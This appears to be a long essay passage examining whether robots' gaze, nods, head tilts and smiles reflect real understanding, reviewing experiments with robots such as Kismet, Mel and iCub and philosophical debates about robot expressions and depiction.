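In another study, Breazeal asked five women to praise, scold, soothe and alert Kismet in various languages, and to signal when they had got the message across. They all relied on its expressions to judge when it had "understood". One woman scolded the robot until it dipped its head, then continued in a lower and lower voice until it frowned. The frown was reasonable evidence that the program had registered a scolding tone, but no evidence that Kismet had understood what she said, since the program would have reacted the same way to any words spoken in that tone.

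### Nodding at the right moment

A robot can also produce backchannels, a listener's brief nods and "mm-hm"s, without processing any words. In 2000, Nigel Ward and Wataru Tsukahara published a rule for timing them in English. The system detects when the speaker's pitch has stayed in roughly the lowest quarter of its usual range for at least 110 milliseconds, after at least 700 milliseconds of speech. It responds 700 milliseconds later, unless it has responded within the previous 800 milliseconds. Simpler systems respond whenever the speaker pauses for long enough.

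Nods timed in this way depend on the speaker's pitch and pauses. They show that the microphone is working and the program has detected speech, but the robot would nod at the same moments if the speaker talked nonsense with the same pitch and pauses. Human listeners in the experiments by Bavelas and colleagues also kept up this kind of response even when they weren't following the story.

People also adapt to the robot's timing. Those who took turns with Kismet, which spoke only in babble, gradually matched its tempo, and Breazeal (2002) reports that interruptions and awkward pauses became less common. A conversation can therefore become smoother because the person has adjusted, even if the robot understands it no better than before.

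### Where the eyes point

A robot's gaze is more informative if the robot sees through its eyes. Infanoid, a Japanese robot modelled on the upper body of a three-year-old, has two cameras in each eye, a wide one covering about 120 degrees and a close-up one covering about 20. Kozima and Yano's *A Robot that Learns to Communicate with Human Caregivers* describes how it shares attention with a person. The wide cameras find a face, the eyes jump to it, and the program uses the close-up to estimate which way the face is turned. The robot then searches in that direction for an object with a striking colour or texture. It can also look back and forth between the face and the object.

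When Infanoid's eyes settle on a toy car, its close-up cameras are pointing at the car, probably because the program has selected it. The gaze does not show what the program has detected about the car. It may have picked out a patch of bright red without classifying it as a toy. The wide cameras also take in much that the robot does not seem to be looking at. A face-tracking program can keep running when the rest of the robot cannot respond, and Holthaus and colleagues warn that showing attention at such times creates false expectations.

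Kismet had cameras in its eyes and two more between them, which turned only with its head, so it could still detect a person after its eyes had turned away. But its gaze did vary with what the program was searching for. When it was searching for a face, it spent 80% of its looking time on a face and 20% on a coloured block. When it was searching for a toy, it spent 28% on the face and 72% on the block.

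Eyes drawn on a screen need not be connected to a robot's sensors. The robot may have its camera in its chest, or may detect people with a laser scanner near the floor. In a 2021 paper, Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke called the difficulty of working out what a robot knows about its surroundings the perceptual belief problem. If a friend is facing the window, we can usually assume she has seen the rain. But a household robot whose eyes face the window may have no camera pointing that way, or may have one but no program for detecting rain.

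Eyes can be informative even if they see nothing. In *Unclogging Our Arteries*, Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) first studied how people use one another's gaze. Two of the researchers walked towards people in a university hallway, sometimes looking to one side just before moving to the other. They bumped into people, brushed against them or had to dodge in 36 of 73 encounters when they looked the wrong way, compared with 13 of 43 when they looked where they were going.

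The researchers then mounted a screen showing a virtual head on a wheeled robot. The robot and a participant started at opposite ends of a corridor 1.85 metres wide, both midway between the walls. When they were 4 metres apart, the head turned towards the lane the robot was about to take. For a second group, the robot had no screen, and a strip of LED lights blinked on that side instead. The robot changed lanes at 2.75 metres, which left people little time to react to the movement itself. All 11 people who saw the lights came within a metre of the robot, which counted as a conflict, compared with 8 of the 16 who saw the head turn.

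Turning the head did not change what the robot could detect. A participant who thought it was checking the lane would have been wrong about its vision but right about where it was going. The robot always moved left, so its head always turned the same way. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to the signal than of how well the signal tracks the robot's plans. The second group also saw no screen, so some of the difference between the groups could have come from seeing a face at all.

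### Expressions chosen by a language model

A language model can use what a person says, unlike timing rules and tone detectors. *Generative Expressive Robot Behaviors using Large Language Models*, published by Karthik Mahadevan and colleagues in 2024, describes an early system that uses one to produce a robot's expressions. The model receives a description of a situation, such as a person waving while walking past. It writes out how a person might respond, translates this into actions the particular robot can perform, such as nodding or flashing a light, and then writes the code. Users can ask for changes in ordinary language.

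Chinmaya Mishra and colleagues used a language model to choose a robot's facial expressions during a conversation. The model predicted an emotion for the robot's next turn from the dialogue so far, and the robot showed that emotion on its face. In the 2025 collection *Dialogue with robots*, Gomez, Kennington and colleagues present this as a sign that language models can control a robot's emotional behaviour in real time, as well as its speech.

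Expressions chosen this way can depend on what people say. If the household robot's owner says in a bright, sing-song voice that her umbrella has blown into the river, a detector like Kismet's might classify this as praise, while a language model could choose a look of concern.

However, the model predicts which emotion suits the conversation, and its prediction may not depend on how the rest of the robot is working. The robot might use one model request to choose the face and another to write the answer. It could look puzzled because the question sounds hard, even though the answer came easily. It could also look confident while its planning program was failing to find the umbrella. Engineers could test for this by making the planning program fail on purpose and checking whether the face changes. A pause before the robot answers may also be misleading, since it could just be the time a request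 takes to travel to a distant server and back.

Commercial robots combine old and new methods. Reachy Mini, a desktop robot that Hugging Face and Pollen Robotics launched in 2025, has a conversation program in which a language model can turn the head or play a recorded "emotion" movement. The conversation can affect which recording the model plays, but not the movement in it. Helix, a system that Figure introduced for its humanoid robots the same year, uses camera images and an instruction in ordinary language to control the head, torso, arms and fingers. It learned from recordings of people operating robots remotely. If the head turns towards a cup before the hand reaches for it, the turn may help the robot find the cup, or it may be a habit copied from the operators that does not affect the grasp.

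Research robots still rely on hidden operators and handwritten rules. Gomez and colleagues describe a study in which a hidden operator controlled a Pepper robot. They also describe a software tool that lets experimenters write rules for a robot's interactions, and experiments on "pretending to tailor" a conversation to a customer. This pretense could improve people's impression of how hard the robot was trying to adapt. The name suggests that a robot could give this impression without adapting much.

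### Expressions that explain the robot

Belkaid proposes designing robots whose behaviour gives people insight into their hidden processes, much as psychologists infer mental processes from what people do. A robot that described every step of its processing aloud would overwhelm its user with useless information. Belkaid would instead base the robot's expressions on quantities it already uses to learn.

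One such quantity comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring the most reward. After each step, it calculates a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, V is its estimate of future reward from a given situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. Belkaid describes Broekens and Chetouani's proposal that a robot should show joy when an outcome is better than predicted and distress when it is worse.

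Suppose the household robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering a cup of tea and 0 for spilling it, and the attempt then ends with no further reward. If it had estimated the value of the attempt at 0.9 and it spills the tea, the error is −0.9 and it grimaces. If it had estimated only 0.1, the error is −0.1 and its face hardly changes. The owner can therefore infer from the grimace that the program had predicted success, which she couldn't infer from the spill alone. She might then investigate why the robot failed at something it should have managed.

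In models that Belkaid helped to develop, repeated failure leads to a state called frustration and long-lasting success to one called boredom. These states are more than labels for a facial display, because they affect the robot's visual attention and so where it looks. Similarly, Kismet's fear process could make the robot turn away as well as look afraid.

People can still misread an accurate signal. Belkaid notes that this has happened in experiments, and wants researchers to test whether robots' signals help people understand how the robots work. The owner might think the grimace meant that the robot was sorry about her carpet, but the robot's prediction error would be just as large if it had spilled the tea on a stone floor. The grimace also would not show that the robot felt distress, or that its estimate had original intentionality.

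A robot's signal can show whether it has understood a request only if the signal depends on the states the robot uses to interpret requests. Suppose the owner says, "Can you bring it in?" and the program assigns a probability of 0.5 to the washing and 0.45 to the parcel on the doorstep. If the robot tilts its head whenever its two best interpretations are this close, she can tell from the tilt that she needs to be more specific. She couldn't tell this from a tilt that depended only on the speech recogniser. But if the program assigns 0.98 to the washing when she meant the cat, the robot will keep its head still. The still head accurately reflects the program's confidence, and she will discover the misunderstanding only when the robot brings in the washing.

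## What do people infer from a robot's gaze, nods and head tilts?

A robot's head tilt can mislead people even when it depends on the right internal state, because they may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Psychologists and roboticists have run many experiments on what people infer from such signals. These experiments test the observers and can't show that a robot understands anything, because participants respond to how the robot looks and moves. Researchers can produce that appearance and movement with a photograph, a script or a hidden operator.

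### Tilted heads and confident arms

In two experiments published in 2015, Martina Mara and Markus Appel asked 402 and 253 people to rate photographs of robots with their heads upright or tilted. The same robots seemed more humanlike and cuter with their heads tilted. The tilt also raised scores for "spine-tinglingness" but did not make the robots less eerie, so the headline of Quartz's *Scientists now know how to make robots less creepy looking* overstates the result. Mara and Appel suggest that people associate a tilted head with submission or a request for protection, because it exposes an artery in the neck and makes a person slightly shorter.

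Nobody in the photographs had asked the robot a question, so participants, who saw the head tilt as cute, couldn't judge whether it came at a sensible moment. The owner who asks her household robot about the rain has that context and may think the robot is puzzled.

In *Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers' perceptions*, 167 online participants saw a robot practising a physical task and had to imagine that they had taught it. The researchers varied where the robot looked, how fast its arm moved and how it paused, and found that these changes affected how confident and how eager to learn it seemed. A teacher might use such impressions to decide whether a pupil needs another demonstration. But the researchers had chosen the pauses, so a teacher who took them as signs of difficulty and offered more help would have been responding to a setting in the experiment.

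Even very simple movements can change people's opinions of a robot. Zaga, De Vries and colleagues (2017) found in *A simple nod of the head* that children rated a robot that did not look very human as more helpful when it made gaze movements. Some of these movements pointed out objects and others were social. The children may have been partly right, since looking towards an object can help someone find it.

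A robot's movement can also affect what people are willing to tell it. In *Human social response toward humanoid robot's head and facial features*, Lee and Breazeal had older people talk about themselves to a remote-controlled robot. The participants were willing to disclose more when the robot moved its neck expressively. An operator was there to hear them, but the same movements might encourage people to confide in an autonomous robot even if its program discarded everything they said.

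### Following a robot's gaze

People have less control over small differences in how fast they react than over what they say about a robot in a questionnaire. In a gaze-cueing experiment, a face looks to one side, and then a target appears on either side. If people respond faster when the target appears where the face is looking, the gaze has drawn their attention.

Abubshait and Wykowska (2020), in *Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting*, seated people opposite iCub, a humanoid robot with movable eyes. The robot looked at the participant and then turned towards one of two screens. Half a second later, a T or a V appeared on one of the screens, and the participant pressed the matching key. The letter was equally likely to appear on either screen, so the robot's gaze did not predict where it would be. People still responded slightly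 faster when the robot was looking at the screen showing the letter. Responses took about half a second, and the average advantage was 8 milliseconds for people who did 96 trials, 13 for those who did 176 and 15 for those who did 256.

The robot's gaze did not predict where the letter would appear (its likelihood ratio was 1), but it still affected people's attention. So when someone's attention follows a robot's eyes, that does not show that they believe the eyes are informative.

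Participants also answered a questionnaire, scored from 0 to 10, about whether they explained iCub's behaviour in terms of mental states. The average score rose from 4.20 to 4.77 in the group that did the fewest trials. It rose least, from 3.98 to 4.06, in the group that did the most trials, which had also shown the largest effect on attention. Abubshait and Wykowska suggest that repetition makes people less motivated to work out why a robot behaves as it does.

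These results are very uncertain. Abubshait and Wykowska had planned to test 63 people, but the lockdowns of 2020 limited them to 27, and they excluded one from the analysis. The changes in questionnaire scores varied much more within each group than between groups. Participants answered half the questions before the task and the other half afterwards, so some of the change may come from differences between the two sets of questions. Abubshait and Wykowska argue that their Bayesian analysis copes better with small samples. It can describe the uncertainty more usefully, though it doesn't replace the data they were unable to collect.

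Henny Admoni and colleagues concluded in 2011 that robot gaze does not reflexively cue human attention. Findings on this conflict, possibly because the robots or tasks differed. People's beliefs about the robot could also matter. Abubshait and Wykowska cite experiments in which gaze had a stronger effect when participants thought it came from an intentional agent, or that the face could see.

Infants respond to a robot's gaze before they have heard much about robots. In 2010, Andrew Meltzoff and colleagues reported that 18-month-olds were more likely to follow a robot's gaze if they had first watched it interact socially with an adult. Yuko Okumura and colleagues found in 2013 that 12-month-olds followed the gaze of both a robot and a person, but that only the person's gaze helped them learn about the object being looked at. An experiment that measures only gaze following may therefore exaggerate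 how similar robots and people are to an infant.

### A conversation with a penguin

Sidner and colleagues studied people's behaviour in a longer interaction, in which a penguin robot called Mel demonstrated a cup and table that could measure how much water was in the cup. Of the 37 participants, 20 met a version that moved its head and wings as it talked. The other 17 met a version that turned to face them at the start and afterwards moved only its beak. Both versions followed the same script and could interpret only a few simple replies, such as "yes" and "okay".

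People looked back at the moving robot about 20 times on average, compared with 13 times for the still one. They also spent longer with it (218 seconds against 183), but they still looked back more often per minute (5.4 times against 4.2). Sidner and colleagues conclude that gestures made the robot "worthy of closer attention". The gestures did not make people like the robot more or learn more from it, and people rated the moving robot as less reliable (3.84 on average, against 5.19). Sidner and colleagues suggest that the robot may have made some movements incorrectly, or that people expect a machine with more moving parts to break down more often.

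When the moving robot first mentioned the cup, it usually turned its head towards the table. Twelve of 19 people turned to look as it named the cup, compared with 6 of 16 who heard the same words from the still robot. This is weak evidence that people followed the head, because 7 of the 16 people with the still robot were already looking at the table. The two groups did not differ on a later sentence.

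Following the robot's head was a good way to find the cup, but people would have been wrong to infer that the robot had seen it. An early version detected the cup from special markers, but couldn't track it fast enough when people moved it. Sidner and colleagues later removed this ability, leaving the robot unable to recognise or locate objects. Its only information about how much water was in the cup came from the table, which sent the measurement by radio.

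Participants also nodded at the robot, although it could not interpret nods during this study. Eleven of the 20 people with the moving robot and 7 of the 17 with the still one nodded clearly at least three times, and one person nodded 17 times. Sidner and colleagues take this to show how automatic nodding is in conversation. If so, researchers can't infer from a nod that the person expects the robot to understand it. People also gesture on the telephone, though they know the other person can't see them.

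People's later reports may also be unreliable. Some who had talked to the still robot thought it had moved. They may have been remembering its first turn towards them, or its beak moving.

### Choosing between two explanations

Many researchers study whether people see a mind behind a robot's behaviour, often in terms of Dennett's intentional stance. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) developed the InStance questionnaire to measure this. It contains 34 short stories about the robot iCub, each told in three photographs. Below each story is a slider with a mental explanation at one end and a mechanical one at the other. In *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, Schellen and Wykowska (2019) give an example in which iCub receives three coins and looks at them. The two explanations are "Because iCub thinks it deserves more" and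 "Because iCub is counting."

On a scale from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental), the average score for 106 Italian speakers was 40.73, and the averages for individual stories ranged from 10 to 78. Of the 89 people unfamiliar with robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations overall and 27 towards mental ones. Marchesi and colleagues conclude that people sometimes adopt the intentional stance towards a humanoid robot.

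They base this partly on a test showing that the average score was significantly above 0. This is weak support, because people who left every slider near the middle out of indecision would also score well above 0. The individual answers are more convincing. Among people unfamiliar with robots, answers tended to cluster towards the two ends of the scale, which suggests that people were making real choices.

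Whether the robot appears with people may affect these choices. Marchesi and colleagues report no difference between stories that showed iCub with people and stories that showed it alone. But their analysis looked at which answers tended to go together, which would not detect a difference in average scores. In their published figures, the 11 stories that showed iCub with one person averaged about 54, while the 21 that showed it alone averaged about 35. The explanations participants could choose from also differed between stories, so the presence of a person may not explain the difference.

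It is also hard to write a purely mechanical explanation. Before the study, 14 people with philosophy degrees rated draft sentences from 0 (totally mechanical) to 10 (totally mental). The mental explanations averaged 8.2, but the mechanical ones averaged 4.3, near the middle of the scale, so Marchesi and colleagues rewrote 15 pairs. The story about the coins still has this problem. To count coins, iCub needs a state that keeps track of how many there are, which would be about the coins in at least a derived sense. Someone who chooses "counting" and means it literally could score lower than someone who chooses "thinks it deserves more" because it's funny, even though the first person might believe the robot has more of a mind.

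No comparable score exists for humans. Marchesi and colleagues tried a version with a person in place of iCub, but participants found it strange to explain someone's movements by motor calibration. An earlier study they describe compared people and robots using pictures and descriptions such as "Ellis burns the cake". Its participants explained the behaviour of humans and robots in similar mental terms, but were less confident about their ratings of the robots.

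Datteri (2026) doubts that such tests measure the intentional stance. Taking the stance in Dennett's sense means treating a system as rational, not just ascribing mental states to it. Datteri argues that people can do either without the other, and that researchers have mostly tested whether people ascribe mental states. The owner of the household robot might say that it wants to keep the washing dry and still expect it to leave the basket out in the rain. She would be ascribing a desire to the robot without expecting it to act rationally on that desire.

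Researchers have used other measures too. In one study that Schellen and Wykowska discuss, mobile rubbish bins moved towards litter, then twisted and bowed. Children often picked up the litter and put it in, and the researchers concluded that the children had attributed intentions to the bins. But the children could have helped without doing so, just as drivers fill the tank when a warning light comes on without supposing that the car intends anything. Another study asked people which of Dennett's stances they had taken towards a remote-controlled chair. That requires participants to understand Dennett's terms and to know how they were thinking.

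*Mental State Attribution to Robots*, a 2022 systematic review by Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, found considerable diversity in how researchers describe and study such attribution. This variety makes results difficult to compare. Galvez and Hanono (2024) looked for valid and reliable questionnaires on whether people attribute mental states to humanoid robots. They could include only 11 of the 501 papers they reviewed, and found no standard instrument.

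### Human timing

Some researchers ask people to guess whether a human is controlling the robot, instead of asking about mental states. They can score these guesses as right or wrong.

People are sensitive to very small differences in the timing of a robot's movements. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* describes experiments in which a robot pointed at or looked at something on a screen. It moved after either a fixed delay or a delay taken from a person's key presses, and participants had to tell which delay was used. In *Autistic traits and sensitivity to human-like features of robot behavior* (2015), participants were sensitive to the difference without being aware of what it was. Those with fewer autistic traits were more sensitive.

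Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022), in *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, made it harder to recognise when a program was controlling a robot. Participants took part in pairs. Each sat beside an iCub robot and shared a task with it, pressing buttons in response to shapes or colours on a screen. Either a program or the other member of the pair, who was in another room, controlled the robot's responses. According to IIT's *Human-like features in robot behaviour*, the researchers based the program's responses on an average human profile and varied them slightly. The program's response delays stayed within the range of human variability, but their distribution did not have the typical human shape.

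Wells reports in *A new robotic twist on the "Turing test" fools human subjects* that participants guessed after 100 trials whether a program or a person was controlling the robot. They were right about half the time when the program was in control, and more than half the time when a person was. Ciardo and colleagues conclude that the program passed a nonverbal version of the Turing test.

The program passed only in a limited sense. People couldn't recognise it reliably, but it may still have seemed less human than a person did. If people are right about the program half the time, they mistake it for a human the other half. Suppose, to invent a figure, that they correctly recognise a human controller 60% of the time. They then say "human" 1.2 times as often when a person is in control, so their guesses still contain some information about who is pressing the buttons.

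Even if people could not distinguish a robot's variable timing from a person's, the robot's timing would not be evidence of thought. A person's delays may vary because some decisions are harder or because attention wanders, but a designer can produce similar variation by adding a random delay before each of the robot's movements.

In *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, iCub appeared to play a card game on a laptop while videos ran on a second screen beside it. In one version, the robot repeated a single pattern of head and eye movements. In the other, it reproduced the movements of a person recorded during an earlier experiment on distraction. The second version's glances were as varied and unpredictable as that person's, but because they were copied from the recording, anyone who inferred that the robot had become interested in the videos would have been wrong.

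Expectations also affect these judgements. In *A Non-Verbal Turing Test*, people looked at objects on a screen while a virtual character either followed their gaze or looked the other way. They judged whether a person or a computer was controlling the character, though it was always a computer. The researchers told them that the other participant was new to the task, cooperative or competitive. Schellen and Wykowska report that the character seemed more human when its gaze fitted the strategy participants expected. Looking away can be a sensible move for a rival, for example, even though it can be a sign of inattention in a partner.

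### What people hear about the machine

People's beliefs about what controls a robot can change their responses even when its behaviour doesn't change. Schellen and Wykowska describe a brain-imaging study in which participants interacted with a robotic avatar. Brain regions involved in thinking about other people's minds were more active when participants believed a person was controlling it than when they believed its actions were preprogrammed. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* discusses another study, in which such regions responded to human partners but not to a robot or a computer program. Brain scans avoid some problems with questionnaires, but they still measure how the observer processes the behaviour.

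Descriptions affect what people infer about a machine's mind even when no robot is present. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), some participants watched a video that explained how language models generate text (Dennett's physical stance), others one about the tasks they are suitable for (the design stance), and others one that presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own (the intentional stance). Presenting the models as companions affected the mental capacities that people attributed to them. Since a video can't change a model, any effect it has on the accuracy of these attributions comes from changing what people believe.

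A language model can also provide this sort of description while a robot is working. In *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026) present a simulated robot whose behaviour stays the same while a language model explains it in terms of mental states, goals or mechanisms. This would let researchers separate the effect of the words from that of the movement. If the household robot said "I'm wondering which one you mean" whenever it tilted its head, its owner might take the tilt for puzzlement because of what it said.

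A robot's words and movements can also come from different sources. In the experiment in *AI or Human?* (2025), a robot gave information about a building and accepted parcels for delivery, and either a language model or a human operator answered for it. Sometimes the robot approached people and kept tracking their heads, and sometimes it stood still and moved only its arm. Head tracking can make a robot look attentive whether a model or a person is composing its answers.

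Many people attribute experiences to a machine even when it makes no gestures. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2024 study in which most of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. People who used it more often tended to attribute more. Using it may have led them to attribute more experience to it, or people who already did so may have been more inclined to use it.

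### Do people believe that the robot wants something?

When the household robot tilts its head, its owner might tell a visitor, "It wants to know whether I meant the washing," without thinking that the robot literally wants anything. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people described moving geometric shapes in terms of beliefs and desires, presumably without thinking that the shapes had minds.

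Researchers often say that people can attribute mental states to a robot without believing that those states are real. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, argues that this is confused, because attributing a desire to a robot means believing that the robot has it. On this account, an owner who only talks as if the robot wanted something has not attributed a desire to it, so researchers can't treat a remark or a questionnaire answer, by itself, as proof that someone has attributed a mental state.

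Datteri distinguishes several things the owner might believe. She might think the robot really wants to know, that it wants nothing, or that she can't tell. She might think something other than a mental state makes her remark true, such as two interpretations with nearly equal probabilities. Or she might regard the robot's desire as part of a story, as people do with a cartoon character's desires. She could also have decided to talk about desires because it helps her predict the robot, whatever she believes. She could get the same InStance score in all six cases.

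Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, asked people about their beliefs more directly. In a pilot study with 66 Swedish-speaking adults, 71.2% chose the statement that today's robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions, 24.2% said they didn't know, and 4.5%, or three people, said that robots have them. When asked whether robots could have thoughts and intentions in principle, 51.5% said no, 30.3% said they didn't know, and 18.2% said yes. Participants then considered a series of claims about minds, such as that thinking requires a nervous system, and answered the second question again. Sixty of the 66 gave the same answer.

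The wording may have influenced these figures. In the English translation, the word "genuine" appears in the statement that today's robots lack thoughts, but not in the statement that they have them or in the statements about robots in principle. Someone who thinks today's robots have thoughts in a loose sense could agree with both statements about today's robots. Part of the apparent difference between today's robots and future ones could therefore come from the word "genuine". The study also used a small convenience sample, so it can't show what people in general believe.

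Even so, very few people in the Swedish study believed that today's robots have thoughts and intentions, whereas most of the US sample attributed some experience to ChatGPT. These results need not conflict, because the Swedish respondents were asked about robots and could say they didn't know, while the US figure included anyone who attributed any degree of experience. People may also think differently about a system they talk to every day.

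Beliefs about whether a robot's mental states are real may make little difference to how well people predict its behavior, as Dennett's account would suggest. Datteri quotes Thellman and Ziemke as saying that they know of no evidence that these beliefs make a difference. The beliefs could matter more to how people treat the robot, such as whether they feel guilty about keeping it waiting for an answer. Datteri also argues that they can affect how humanlike a robot's mind seems, and so how people interact with it.

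Experiments could test people's predictions as well as asking for their impressions. Suppose a robot that can't detect the cup, like the later version of Mel, is giving its demonstration when someone quietly moves the cup to the other end of the table. Before the robot turns its head again, the experimenter asks each participant where it will look. Someone who took its first look as a sign that it could see the cup would expect it to look at the new place, and would discover the mistake when it turned towards the old one.

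## Is a robot's smile or nod a real expression, a depiction or a deception?

Roboticists often say that a robot smiled even when they hesitate to say that it is happy. Breazeal usually put Kismet's "happiness" in quotation marks, but Proudfoot points out that Breazeal and others wrote about the robot's smiles, frowns and grins without them. Proudfoot thinks this was a mistake because a smile is more than the position of the lips. Other writers compare a robot's smile to a puppet's, and some call it a deception.

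### Smiling mouths and human faces

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that "a smiling mouth smiles only in a human face", yet two dots and a curve inside a circle also seem to make a smiling face. Proudfoot explains the remark by distinguishing two senses of "smiling". In the anatomical sense, the word describes only the shape of a face. Kismet smiled in this sense, as does an emoticon or a patient whose orthodontist asks him to smile into a mirror. In the embedded sense, a smile is a gesture that means something, such as friendliness.

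A display is a smile in the embedded sense only if it belongs to a varied and mobile play of features. Wittgenstein imagines someone who has only ever seen faces with one fixed smile. Until he sees a face change, he takes the smile to be just part of the face's anatomy. Wittgenstein also imagines a face that snaps between only five positions, and doubts that its smile would really be a smile. Unlike that face, Kismet's moved smoothly between expressions, but Proudfoot finds its range too small and its movements too regular.

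Better engineering could presumably fix that. But a smile also needs a place in what Wittgenstein called a form of life, the activities and reactions that surround it. Someone can move chess pieces according to the rules without playing chess. If a man's looks of sorrow and joy alternated with the ticking of a clock, they would not form the pattern we call grief. The surroundings also determine what kind of smile it is. A man's smile in a picture seems kind if we imagine him watching a child play, and malicious if we imagine him watching an enemy suffer.

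Proudfoot argues that Kismet's smile wasn't friendly, kindly or malicious, because Kismet had none of the other behaviour that goes with those attitudes. It smiled when somebody appeared after a dull period, as a person might, but it couldn't do anyone a favour or gloat over a rival. She calls it a "smiling-machine", by analogy with a pianola, which turns holes in a paper roll into notes without understanding anything. A smiling-machine produces the right display in response to things that make people smile, but it doesn't express an emotion or communicate.

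Unlike Searle's argument, this one does not depend on whether the robot feels anything. On Wittgenstein's view, a happy feeling would not be enough to make a lip movement a smile. We can therefore judge a robot by Proudfoot's requirements without first deciding whether it is conscious, though we would have to observe more than a single smile.

Wittgenstein also held that we see joy in a person's face rather than infer it from the movement of his features, and that expressing an emotion is part of having it. This view fits the experience of meeting a delighted friend better than Breazeal's description of a face as a window into internal states. But people can be wrong about the joy they see, so they still need to know how reliably a smile indicates joy.

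### Do babies smile?

Infants seem to fail the same test. Wittgenstein said that a newborn child can't be friendly, malicious or thankful, because these require a complicated pattern of behaviour. Psychologists usually date the first social smiles to about two months, when a baby's life is still very simple. If the test implies that a baby of that age doesn't really smile at its parents, many people would reject the test.

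Proudfoot replies that we should soften Wittgenstein's remarks about newborns. A baby's expressions are more varied and irregular than Kismet's and occur in many more situations. Wittgenstein allowed that a child who stares at something, reaches for it and cries out is expressing a desire. We could similarly call a baby's smile a primitive expression of pleasure or friendliness.

This is a reasonable answer, but it makes smiling a matter of degree. If a baby's smile counts because it is enough like an adult's, a robot's smile could count for the same reason. Proudfoot could add that babies grow into people whose smiles have full meaning, partly because their parents treat their early smiles as meaningful. That would distinguish babies from Kismet, but not from a robot that learned from people in the same way.

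### Ten years with the same robot

Suppose the household robot has lived with its owner for ten years, and its face can change as subtly as hers. Before she comes home from hospital, it moves her chair to the window because she will be tired, and it smiles when she arrives. It smiles less at a visitor who once kicked it. We could then sensibly ask whether one of its smiles was friendly, because the robot does other things that count as friendly or unfriendly.

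This robot would seem to meet both of Proudfoot's requirements, unless the face and the life have to be human. But Wittgenstein also called the wagging of a dog's tail a primary symbol of friendliness, and a dog has neither a human face nor a human life, although it shares much of its life with people. If a dog can express friendliness, there is a good case that a robot that shared people's lives as fully could too.

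A critic could reply that the history means something only to the owner. Friendship is between people who fall ill, need one another and can be let down, and the robot may have nothing to lose. This objection is stronger against a look of grief, which would require the robot to have lost something that mattered to it, than against a smile of greeting, which requires much less.

A nod may require even less. Suppose the owner asks the robot to wake her at seven and it nods. The nod works as agreement if the robot then wakes her, or warns her beforehand that it can't. Robots can already do this. But a robot whose nods usually work as agreement might sometimes nod only because its owner has paused. A nod can express agreement because it has a place in a form of life, but that doesn't guarantee that the robot has registered a particular request.

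### The marble, the statue and David

People talk to robots and shake their hands even though they know the robots are machines. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, explain this by comparing robots with puppets and ventriloquists' dummies. A depiction represents a character or scene without being that character or scene. Someone in front of Michelangelo's *David* can point and say "That is marble", "That is a statue" or "That is David, about to fight Goliath" without confusing anyone. Clark and Fischer think people can likewise regard a robot as a machine, as a prop that represents someone, or as the character it represents.

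When the humanoid robot Asimo kicks a ball to a man called Ben, Ben sees a machine propel the ball and imagines a character kicking it to him. An audience watching *Hamlet* has to imagine medieval Denmark, but Asimo's fictional character is in the room with Ben, and the ball that reaches him is real.

In one recorded encounter, a robot called Smooth offered water to three Danish adults. One of them, whom Clark and Fischer call Beth, took a glass. When Smooth said "Cheers!" she raised her glass and said it back, although the robot had no arms to raise one. She then turned to her companions, still smiling at the robot, and spoke in Danish, a language it had not used. Clark and Fischer say that this would have been very impolite in front of a person, and conclude that she had switched from treating Smooth as a character to treating it as a machine.

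They also discuss a study in which 90 children and teenagers, aged 9 to 15, spent 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said it had feelings and 89% said a person could sell it. These answers are consistent if "Robovie" refers to the character in one question and the machine in the other. They are also consistent if the children thought people can sell things with feelings, such as dogs, so the study is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears.

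Some people play along with a robot's social behavior, and others don't. When the robot dog Aibo said hello and asked how people were, some answered politely, but one man ignored the greeting and told it to go straight. About half the people who typed messages to a robot receptionist began with a greeting. Clark and Fischer cite this variation as evidence against the media equation, an older theory that people respond to machines socially without thinking about it.

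### Do people need to pretend?

Petersen and Almor (2023), in *Anthropomorphism, not depiction, explains interaction with social robots*, offer what may be a simpler explanation. They argue that general cognitive processes explain the same behaviour, since people also behave this way toward things that don't depict anyone. A driver may beg or scold a car that won't start, for example. In their reply to the commentaries, *On depicting social agents* (2023), Clark and Fischer answer that the driver isn't really interacting with the car, which just sits there. A robot takes turns in a conversation, and people interpret what it does partly by asking what its makers intended. Talking to a robot therefore involves more than scolding a car, but the same tendency to see minds in things may contribute to both.

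Veit and Browning, in *Social Robots and the Intentional Stance*, suggest that Dennett's stances could explain why people change their attitude so quickly. Beth could take the intentional stance while accepting a drink and the design stance a moment later, without any lasting view about what the robot was. They intend this to supplement the depiction theory. Clark and Fischer agree that the intentional stance suits the character and the design stance the physical robot, but add that people must attribute the mental states they believe they were meant to attribute.

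Keeping track of what a character is supposed to have seen helps an audience follow a puppet show, but it is a poor way to predict a robot. The makers of the household robot may want its owner to think that it has seen the rain, but whether it will bring in the washing depends on whether it has detected the rain.

In *Taking a Strong Interactional Stance*, Förster, Broz and Neerincx think the theory underestimates automatic responses. They describe a man teaching words to Deechee, a childlike robot. He had instructions to talk to it as if to a two-year-old, but soon switched to single words because he thought they would suit its learning algorithm. After several sessions of this, the robot said "done" at the wrong moment, and he told it not to say that. When it did so again, he explained that he was the one who said "well done". He had apparently decided to treat Deechee as a machine but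 could not do so consistently.

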